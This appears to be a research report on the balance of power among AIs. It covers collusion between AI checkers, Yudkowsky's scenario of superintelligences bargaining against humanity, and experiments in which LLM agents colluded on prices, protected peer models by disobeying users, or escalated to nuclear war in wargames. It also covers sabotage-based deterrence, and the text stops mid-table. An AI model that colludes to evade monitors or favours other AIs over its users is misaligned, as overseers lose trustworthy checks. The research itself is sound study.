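Arbel and colleagues reply that an escaped AI would be "unbanked". It would need computing power to act, and without an A-corp it could not lawfully own the money to pay for that computing power. They suggest that governments enforce the system by controlling access to computing power and to American markets.

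Brin's scheme is much better suited to restraining AIs with something to lose than to preventing misuse. Refusing to deal would probably work well against an AI that wants to run a legitimate business, but it's less convincing against one that can steal what it needs. Refusing to deal also shares a weakness that Brin finds in regulation, because individuals gain by opting out. Everyone is safer if outlaws get no computing power, but each seller can profit by renting them a little. And an AI that a criminal group runs for fraud may never have wanted public trust, so the threat of losing it would have no effect.

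### Drexler's alternative

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, also wants to set AIs against each other, but without giving them identities, property or a general rivalry. In 2022 he argued that people could get reliable answers from a group of very capable AIs even if they trusted none of them individually. He wrote about the idea again in "AI Safety Without Trusting AI", published in *AI Prospects* in January 2025.

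In his design, some AIs propose answers to a question and others look for mistakes or deception. The organisation running them picks systems with different training and objectives, limits what they can send to each other, and gives each one only the information its task requires. It also uses fixed models that treat every question as new, so that no AI can repay another for earlier help. A conspiracy would need every critic to join in, because a single honest one could expose it.

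A group of critics is more likely to catch a flaw if its members are diverse. If each critic has a 50% chance of spotting a planted flaw, and they err independently, three critics all miss it 12.5% of the time and ten all miss it about 0.1% of the time. If the ten are copies with the same blind spot, they all miss it 50% of the time.

Drexler and Brin disagree most sharply about whether AIs should remember each other. Brin told a reader that incentives for accountability work only on entities with individuality, and a reputation is useless unless others remember it. But AIs that remember each other and meet repeatedly can also learn which of them will honor an agreement to collude. Drexler gives up reputation to keep them from learning this.

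Drexler set out to refute the view that highly intelligent AIs would inevitably collude, so he only needs to show that some arrangements would prevent it. Pointing to one arrangement that fails doesn't refute him, but anyone building such a system still has to find one that works. That may be hard with today's models, which learn from much of the same text. Many customers also want agents that remember them and can use the internet, roughly the opposite of what he recommends. An organisation could still keep a panel of restricted AIs for its most important decisions and have it check the work of less restricted agents.

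A single laboratory could set up such a panel without waiting for a registry, a court or its competitors' agreement. But the panel would have no effect on AIs that other people run, which are the ones a balance of power is supposed to restrain.

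## Whether AIs would collude instead of checking each other

Brin's rival AIs and Drexler's panels of critics both fail if the AIs that should report a fault keep quiet. In this debate, collusion means that actors who should check one another coordinate instead, whether or not they communicate. If ten AIs approve flawed work, we can't tell from their approvals alone whether they colluded.

AIs that fail to report one another may have made an explicit agreement, with one offering another something for its silence. They may have coordinated tacitly, each having learned from its rewards that it does better when it leaves the others alone. Or they may share a blind spot, since systems built from similar data by similar methods can all miss the same flaw. In that case, each is honest when it reports finding nothing.

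When AIs share a blind spot, they let flawed work through without coordinating, so they aren't colluding. Shared blind spots and collusion need different remedies. Blocking messages makes an explicit agreement much harder, but AIs can still coordinate tacitly by watching what the others do. A bigger reward for reporting faults might break up either kind of coordination, but it can't make an AI report a flaw it doesn't see.

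### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Drexler

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks the natural result is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

In his example, an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples designs a new technology, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the design for danger. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. The checker studies the designer's code, confirms that the commitment is real, and approves. Humans can't read a superintelligence's code this way, so they can't join the bargain. The two AIs don't need similar goals, because each prefers half the universe to none. Only AIs with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to offer each other, and nobody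 knows how to train such a pair.

The argument that AIs would collude depends heavily on their being able to trust each other's commitments. A modern model consists of billions of weights, and nobody knows how to tell from them whether it will keep a promise. Yudkowsky agrees that human-level minds couldn't verify each other's commitments this way, but says the AIs might not need to, because they could build a third AI that would visibly enforce the split.

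People also make bargains without reading each other's minds, by using contracts, courts and control over things the other side needs. An AI that feared a stronger AI might prefer an alliance with the humans who own the chips and power stations. This is a good reply while humans still own the chips and power stations, but Yudkowsky is mostly worried about AIs that could take them.

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can readily avoid collusion among superintelligent AIs that only answer questions. His later *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes how to make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligence. The approach relies on keeping the AIs different and separate, and on one of them being able to gain by betraying the rest.

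Yudkowsky and Drexler are partly talking about different kinds of AI. Yudkowsky's AIs have long-term goals and can study one another, while Drexler's answer limited questions and don't remember who helped them before. Two unrestricted superintelligences would probably reach a bargain, and a large, carefully restricted panel of AIs probably would not. If so, whether AIs collude depends largely on which kind people build.

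### How large a reward for informing must be

Suppose two AIs check each other's work and have found a way to cheat that is worth 40 to each if both stay silent. (All the numbers here are invented.) If only one informs, it collects a reward and the other loses 50. The informer then has a 30% chance of losing 100 to retaliation, an average loss of 30. If both inform, they split the reward and face no penalty or retaliation.

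| What A does | A's payoff if B stays silent | A's payoff if B informs |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 40 | −50 |
| Informs for a reward of 50 | 20 | 25 |
| Informs for a reward of 80 | 50 | 40 |

If A is sure that B will stay silent, informing pays only when

reward > A's share of the joint gain + chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation.

Here the reward must exceed 40 + 30 = 70. If the chance of retaliation doubles to 60%, the reward must exceed 100.

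A smaller reward can still work if A doubts that B will stay silent. With a reward of 50, A does better by informing whenever it thinks the chance that B will inform is above about 21%. This helps explain why Drexler wants to limit what the AIs know about each other. It also shows why reading code is so important to Yudkowsky's argument, since an AI that has verified its partner's commitment has no such doubts.

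The joint gain may also be much larger than 40. If A gains 40 from the cheating in every round, and the cheating has a 90% chance of continuing after each one, A gains 400 on average and the reward must exceed 430. If the prize is half the universe, people can't offer a comparable reward. Rewards for informing are therefore more promising against small, short-lived schemes than against a joint takeover.

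### Experiments with prices

The most detailed experiments on tacit coordination come from economics, where researchers can measure collusion by how far prices rise. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market with two firms, each with a pricing agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, both agents set a price and then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. They could leave notes for themselves but communicate with each other only through their prices. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting collusion or revealing that the competitor was also an AI.

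Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. The prompt that simply repeated that profit was important led to total profits close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower with the other prompt, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales.

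The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. When the researchers rewound a run and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent charged more. The agents also tended to answer a price cut with cuts of their own that lasted several rounds, much as members of a human cartel might. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so avoiding them is probably not the whole explanation.

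In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that had led to the higher prices. After two years of progress in AI, the average price was still closer to the monopoly price than to the competitive one, at 1.79 compared with 1.92 and 1.47.

Other experiments have found more elaborate coordination. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and ended up dividing the market between them. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs, in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

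Real competitors are rarely identical, so *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which differences between agents bring prices down. The agents were versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, while "short-sighted" ones pursued immediate profit.

| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
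|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one simpler trial-and-error algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller (both patient) | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the standard theory of cartels. A short-sighted seller takes the quick profit from undercutting, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't punish the rival for cutting them. The simpler algorithm couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. Adding competitors eventually broke up the collusion, but prices were higher with three agents than with two.

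The result for model size is more worrying for plans to have a small, trusted model monitor a large one. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it, so their difference in ability gave each a role in the collusion. But the smaller model shared in the profits, and a monitor need not.

Instructions may reduce collusion, but the evidence is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to prompts telling them to avoid collusion. But when Fish and colleagues told their agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken a cartel, the average price hardly changed (1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction).

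Collusion is easier in a simulated market than under a well-designed system of oversight, because the agents see each other's prices, face the same choice hundreds of times, and get no reward for reporting one another. Still, the experiments show that AIs can coordinate without exchanging messages or reading each other's code. They don't test Yudkowsky's bargain, which he expects only from AIs above the human level. Every case in which collusion between today's models broke down is therefore consistent with his view.

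### Shared mistakes

An AI that has every reason to report a fault can still fail to notice it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

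Models from the same company shared more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they will make different mistakes. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

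Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges on a panel were wrong on 51 items out of 1,000, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation).

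For this panel the answer is about 2.2. With the same correlation, 100 judges would be worth only about 2.5.

Using models from many developers doesn't remove the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 leading models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of questions. A statistical model that already allowed for correlated errors predicted 2.3%.

Some of this overlap arises because most models get hard questions wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, and suggested that overlapping training data and similar training methods might be responsible. But these figures probably exaggerate the models' shared blind spots, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The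 finding by Kim and colleagues is stronger evidence of shared blind spots, because difficulty alone doesn't explain why two models choose the same wrong answer, although a tempting wrong option might.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much a different kind of checker helps. Let *p* and *q* be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and let *c* be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

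*pq* + *c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

The study compared 15 open-weight models with detectors that use a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of detector, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If two models each accepted 20% of false claims and their errors were correlated at 0.36, both would accept 9.8% of the false claims. At 0.26, both would accept 8.2%. If each model accepted only 10% of false claims, both would accept 4.2%, even with the correlation at 0.36.

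Mixing families had an even smaller measured benefit. Joint acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with this detector and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A checker from a different family may be worse than one from the same family if it checks less carefully.

This is hard to extrapolate to more capable AIs. They may share a larger fraction of their errors, as the more accurate models already do, but they should also make fewer. The remaining errors could be the most dangerous, because they would tend to be on questions that people can't check either.

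### Models that protect other models

In the pricing experiments, agents coordinated because it was profitable. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that models may also protect each other when nobody has given them a reason to. The study told eight leading models from American and Chinese developers about their past interactions with another AI. Nobody asked the models to protect that AI, but to protect it, all eight disobeyed their users' instructions. They did this even when they recognised the other AI as uncooperative, and more often when it was cooperative, at rates of up to 99%.

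A model that favours its peers needs a larger reward to inform on them. In the earlier example, A's report leaves B with a loss of 50 instead of a gain of 40. If A gives B's payoff half as much weight as its own, this difference of 90 counts as a loss of 45 to A, so the reward must exceed 115 instead of 70.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models for similar behaviour across seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most apparent concern for other models, and both Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more towards models from their own family. Opus 4.8 was also more helpful when it had to give up less to help, which is some evidence that a reward for informing could work. The researchers warn that such concern could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate with each other, but they can't tell whether concern for the other model caused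 the behaviour.

Unwanted cooperation also appears to have occurred outside these experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes how OpenAI agents coordinated without permission for several days during the Hugging Face break-in. METR has also documented agents that gave up their own chance of completing a task to benefit their group, according to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). Agents on the same side are a weaker test of collusion than rivals with a reason to expose each other, but these cases make it harder to assume that each agent will pursue only its own reward.

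This tendency could be a by-product of how developers train today's models, so a more capable AI might not have it. Developers might also remove it through training. But that training might only teach models to hide it, and a more capable model would probably hide it better.

### Making the checks more robust

Before relying on AI checkers, an organisation can plant flaws in documents or programs, see which AIs miss the same ones, and choose accurate AIs whose misses overlap least. Chen found that combining models helps when they fail on different questions, but that simply adding more does not. Adding a human expert or an ordinary program that tests code may help more than adding another language model.

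Some shared errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 11% were. The test misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

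Using checkers from different developers should reduce favouritism within a model family, although the peer-preservation results suggest that some would remain. Different training would probably help more if it gave the checkers different aims and methods, as was the case when the pricing experiments paired a language model with a simpler algorithm. Giving the checkers different information, so that each sees less, would make it harder for them to enforce a secret bargain but also harder to spot misconduct.

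Each checker also needs its own reward for the faults it finds, and its operators could change its partners often so that no pair works together for long. Nobody knows how large those rewards would have to be for models that tend to protect each other. Researchers could find out by offering models a growing reward for exposing a peer and recording the amount at which they accept. Those measurements would replace the invented numbers in the payoff table.

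## Escalation between AI-armed rivals

Rivals that don't collude may fight instead, which could be worse. They can escalate into a war that neither side wanted, which is puzzling if both are sensible. War destroys things they both value, so they should prefer to agree in advance on the division that the war would have produced.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why states sometimes fight when a deal would leave both better off. Waltz argued that states fight because no authority prevents it. Fearon thinks this explains why they are able to fight, but not why they fail to reach a deal.

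### The range of deals both sides prefer

Suppose states A and B both want a prize worth 100 (the numbers here are invented). If they fight, A has a 30% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. On average, A gets 30 − 10 = 20 from a war and B gets 70 − 10 = 60. Any peaceful split that gives A between 20 and 40 is better for both than war.

In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and the costs are fractions of the prize, both sides prefer peace when

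*p* − A's cost < A's share < *p* + B's cost.

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so anything that reduces those losses leaves less room for a deal. AI could reduce them. A state that attacks with software risks few soldiers, and an AI with copies of its weights stored elsewhere may lose little when someone destroys a data centre.

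The range also depends on whether the prize can be divided. Fearon thinks it usually can, because states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. Sole control of an AI that could dominate everyone else would be much harder to divide.

### How the range disappears

Suppose A has secretly developed a cyberweapon and now puts its chance of winning at 60%, while B still puts A's chance at 30%. A won't accept less than 50 and B won't accept less than 60, which adds up to more than the prize. No deal is possible when

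A's estimate of its chance − B's estimate of A's chance > the two costs combined.

Here the estimates differ by 30 points, which is more than the combined costs of 20. A could tell B about the weapon, but a bluffing A would make the same claim, so B has little reason to believe it. A could prove the claim by revealing the flaw the weapon exploits, but then B would fix the flaw. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake without giving away its plans.

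A deal can also fail when both sides know exactly how strong they are, if one of them is about to become stronger. Suppose the prize is worth 100 a year for two years, a war in the first year decides who gets it in both, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A has a 30% chance of winning now, but it is training an AI that will raise its chance to 90% next year. If B attacks now, it gets 140 − 10 = 130 on average. If B waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year A could get 90 − 10 = 80 on average by fighting, so it will leave B no more than 20. Peace therefore gives B at most 120, so B attacks.

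Both sides would do better than war if A could bind itself to a deal. A could offer B the whole prize this year and 40 next year. B would then get 140 instead of the 130 it expects from war, and A would get 60 instead of 50. But once its AI is ready, A can get 80 by fighting and has no reason to settle for 60, which Fearon calls a commitment problem.

The longer the prize lasts, the smaller the shift B can tolerate. If the prize lasts two years, peace is possible as long as A's chance rises no higher than 80%. If it lasts ten years, B attacks when it expects A's chance to rise above about 36%, because one year of concessions can't make up for nine years of weakness. If a lead in AI could last indefinitely, even a small expected shift might cause a war.

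An advantage to striking first has a similar effect. If A has a 45% chance of winning the one-year prize when it attacks first and a 20% chance when B does, A must receive at least 35 to keep the peace and B must receive at least 70, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself. In July 1914, European leaders had extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had previously lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages usually narrow the range of acceptable splits and make other disputes harder to settle.

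*War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, analysts can use the bargaining model to identify what makes a war between AI actors more likely, but not to predict one.

### From war with AIs to war among them

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AIs. He assumes that the AIs' goals conflict with ours, that they can anticipate an opponent's decisions, and that they are roughly as powerful as humans. If they were vastly stronger, they would have no reason to bargain with us.

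Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win a war between them, because test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and nobody can read an AI's plans from its weights. The two sides might still make the same estimate if they were uncertain in the same way. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because AIs may analyse evidence differently and partly because many people will refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent.

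He also expects large shifts in power, because AIs improve with more data and chips, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may learn to improve themselves. Some compromises would also shift power. An AI that humans allowed to improve itself a little would be a little stronger in the next negotiation, while an AI that accepted an off-switch would be much weaker. A kill switch is unusually hard to bargain over because agreeing to it changes who would win if the agreement broke down.

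Goldstein's other concern is how a war would stay limited. Armies often stop at focal points, which are lines that both sides recognise without discussing them, such as a coastline or the first use of a nuclear weapon. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so it would gain nothing from an understanding to spare each other's cities.

Much, but not all, of this applies to conflict among AIs. Shifts in power would be at least as large if both sides were improving. Disagreements about strength might be smaller, because two copies of one model would probably draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, but their evidence would differ if each had hidden some of its chips or cyberweapons. Two AIs would also find focal points more easily, since each could spare the other's stored weights. That would protect the AIs but not the people who relied on the same power grid.

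If the AIs are obedient and work for rival states, those states still have cities to lose and the old focal points still apply. The danger then is that AIs make power shift faster, make strength harder to judge, and give their governments aggressive advice.

### Wargames played by language models

Several experiments have tested what language models do in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a model play eight fictional countries at once for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in sudden, hard-to-predict ways, and most escalated even when the game began without a conflict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

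Those models are now very old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more detailed simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

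At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, mostly tactical weapons, which are meant for military targets in the disputed area. Payne counted 268 nuclear threats and attacks, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
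|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

*Wins exclude the three games in which a model played itself.*

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when a game had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in every game with one. In the other games it usually announced restraint and kept to it, which its opponents learned to exploit. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the 19th. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to carry out its threats. The bargaining model predicts roughly this kind of escalation, since a player that will lose everything on a known date gains nothing by waiting. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

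Payne also included accidents, in which the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one and told only that player. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began with such accidents, although it had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and the large nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models separate questions instead of having them play a game, and found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, with variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, though they threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

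These results are closer than they look. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions by the two players combined. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games would include one. The rest of the difference may come from the scenarios, or from players provoking each other, which can't happen when a model answers a single question.

### How much the games prove

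A common objection is that a model's behaviour in a game is weak evidence of how a system would behave if a government deployed it. Some of the behaviour in Payne's games closely followed the instructions, which described one leader as unpredictable and, in some cases, told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Rivera and colleagues likewise warn that their prompts probably affected their results.

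Small changes to the set-up can have large effects. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%. Making its answers less random cut the score by up to 48%. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine chose a move when the same decision was part of an academic game. Jensen and colleagues also report that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

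Rivera and colleagues reply that military users will also give their systems goals and background information, so the games may still be informative. The models' inconsistency is also a problem in itself. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but those humans could receive advice that would have been different if they had asked again.

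Better prompts are also a weaker remedy in a real contest than in an experiment, because Elbaum and Panter controlled every country in their game, while a real government controls only its own AI. GPT-5.2 lost every no-deadline game against another model, largely because its opponents exploited its restraint. A government that saw its own system lose this way might remove the calming instructions.

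The games are therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed AI would escalate. But they give a government good reason to test how its own system responds to deadlines, accidents and hostile opponents before relying on its advice.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivalry between AI powers can be stable. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and if it lost that control, every state would be in danger. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain sole control, and expect states that understand this not to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

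The sabotage could begin with spying and then move to covert interference, such as corrupting a model's training data. If that failed, a state could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data centre. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

In the two-year example, sabotage gives B an alternative to waiting or going to war. If B can disable A's training run, A's chance of winning stays at 30% and B can expect a deal worth 60 to 80 each year, so B may no longer gain by attacking. This works only if B knows about the training run, can reach it, and has made clear what it would sabotage, and if A does not start a war in response.

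Rivals can observe each other's buildings much more easily than their research. A satellite photograph of a data centre can't show whether the AIs inside are serving customers or designing their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on espionage to find out, and say that a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. That may be true today, but companies could improve their security. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose inspections by AIs that would report only whether a site was complying, so that the site could keep its other secrets.

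Data centres are within rivals' reach for now. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. But the threat of attack is weaker if a developer spreads training across many sites or keeps copies of its model weights elsewhere, and destroying a data centre doesn't destroy what the researchers have learned.

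The main red line in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research with no human involvement. The line is clear in theory, but a laboratory could approach it gradually by giving its AIs a larger share of the work each month. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argues that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections have it taking months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if it proved faster. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. For example, the United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold.

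Restraint after an attack may be the hardest condition to meet. A state that loses a training run worth billions must decide whether to accept the loss or hit back, possibly without knowing who was responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps to hide sabotage. A state could therefore also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on which responses count as more serious than others, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

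### The dispute over coercion

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that threatening to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote that phrase, answer that the bid is the coercive act and the threat is self-defence.

Their answer is convincing if a state has openly set out to dominate the others, but less so if nobody can tell what a project is for. A government might build a powerful AI because it fears that its rival will build one first. Each would then see its own project as defensive and the other's as a bid for dominance. In that case, the threat could be coercive even though the state making it sincerely believed that it was defending itself.

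Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that success is worth 1,000 to a state and the project costs 100. If the state loses only that 100 when a rival sabotages the project, trying is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 90%. If the rival also imposes a penalty of 400, a chance above about 64% is enough to deter the state. So unless sabotage is nearly certain to work, deterrence depends on an extra punishment, which is the part of the threat most likely to start a wider conflict.

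Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a determined state. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would warn its rivals. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage can gain time, but a weaker argument that MAIM would be stable, because one side keeps building while the other keeps attacking.

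They also argue that many of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A state with poor intelligence, for example, might attack too early even if there were no such policy. That is fair, but some of their proposals add new risks. They want states to develop more cyberattacks against AI projects, and a state that found one already planted in its data centres might think a strike was coming.

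### What separates a stand-off from a spiral

A stand-off is more likely to last if power shifts slowly compared with the time rivals need to negotiate. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capability for this reason. The cap would have to bind both sides, and each would need a way to verify that the other was complying.

In the bargaining model, rivals can avoid war without knowing each other's strength exactly, as long as their estimates differ by less than what they would together lose by fighting. The more damage a war would do, the further apart their estimates can be, so nuclear-armed states have more room for error than two AIs fighting over computers.

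Each side must also be able to respond after the other strikes first. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines. MAIM deliberately leaves AI projects vulnerable, so each state's ability to sabotage or retaliate has to survive instead. If one state's AI were about to find a rival's spies, fix its own state's security flaws and track the rival's submarines, the rival would have a strong reason to act before the AI finished.

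Finally, leaders need ways to stop an escalation. They need time to find out whether an attack was an accident, a response that both sides will recognise as limited, and a way to back down without losing everything. None of the models in Payne's games tried to back down.

The United States and China probably meet most of these conditions today. Both have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, their best models are months apart, and their largest data centres are easy to find. The main weakness is that outsiders can't see the research inside a laboratory. If AI research becomes fully automated inside existing data centres, satellites may have no new buildings to photograph, and the other government will have to guess at its rival's progress when deciding whether to attack.

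## Competition that nobody governs

Rivals can avoid both collusion and war and still end up in a situation that none of them wanted. In this ungovernable outcome, no actor wins, and no person or institution can change the overall direction. Many people may see the problem, and some may have power over their own company, country or AI. But anyone who changes course alone loses ground to those who don't, and nobody can make everyone change together.

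Ungoverned competition differs from escalation, where the leaders of two rival states could usually end the danger by agreeing to stop. It also differs from a takeover by one AI, because that AI could choose to change direction.

Harmful competition can still be governed. Factories competed for decades by dumping their waste in rivers, until governments made dumping expensive. AI companies will probably do some harm by competing too, so the harder question is whether anyone will still be able to correct that harm.

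### A race in which safety costs speed

A simple version of the problem is a race to build the first very powerful AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled such a race with these rules:

- There are *n* teams. Each has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
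- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

The number *e* measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If *μ* is large, ability matters much more than skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another.

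| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including its own | *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*) |
| Only its own ability | its ability ÷ (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's ability | its lead over the second-best team ÷ *e* |

Suppose two fully hostile teams compete (*e* = 1) and *μ* is 1. Team A has an ability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5. If neither team knows either one's ability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, A wins, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each team knows only its own ability, A chooses 0.4 and the chance is 60%. If both teams know both abilities, A chooses 0.3 and the chance is 70%.

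A takes the most risk in the last case because B knows exactly what it must do to win. If A chose a safety level of 0.4, its score would be 0.4. B could win by choosing a safety level of 0.05, which would give it a score of 0.45 and a 5% chance of success. B would prefer that to losing because it thinks A's success is as bad as a disaster. A can prevent this only by raising its score to 0.5, which B can't beat even with no precautions.

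The next table averages over all the abilities that the teams might have.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | No abilities known | Own ability known | All abilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
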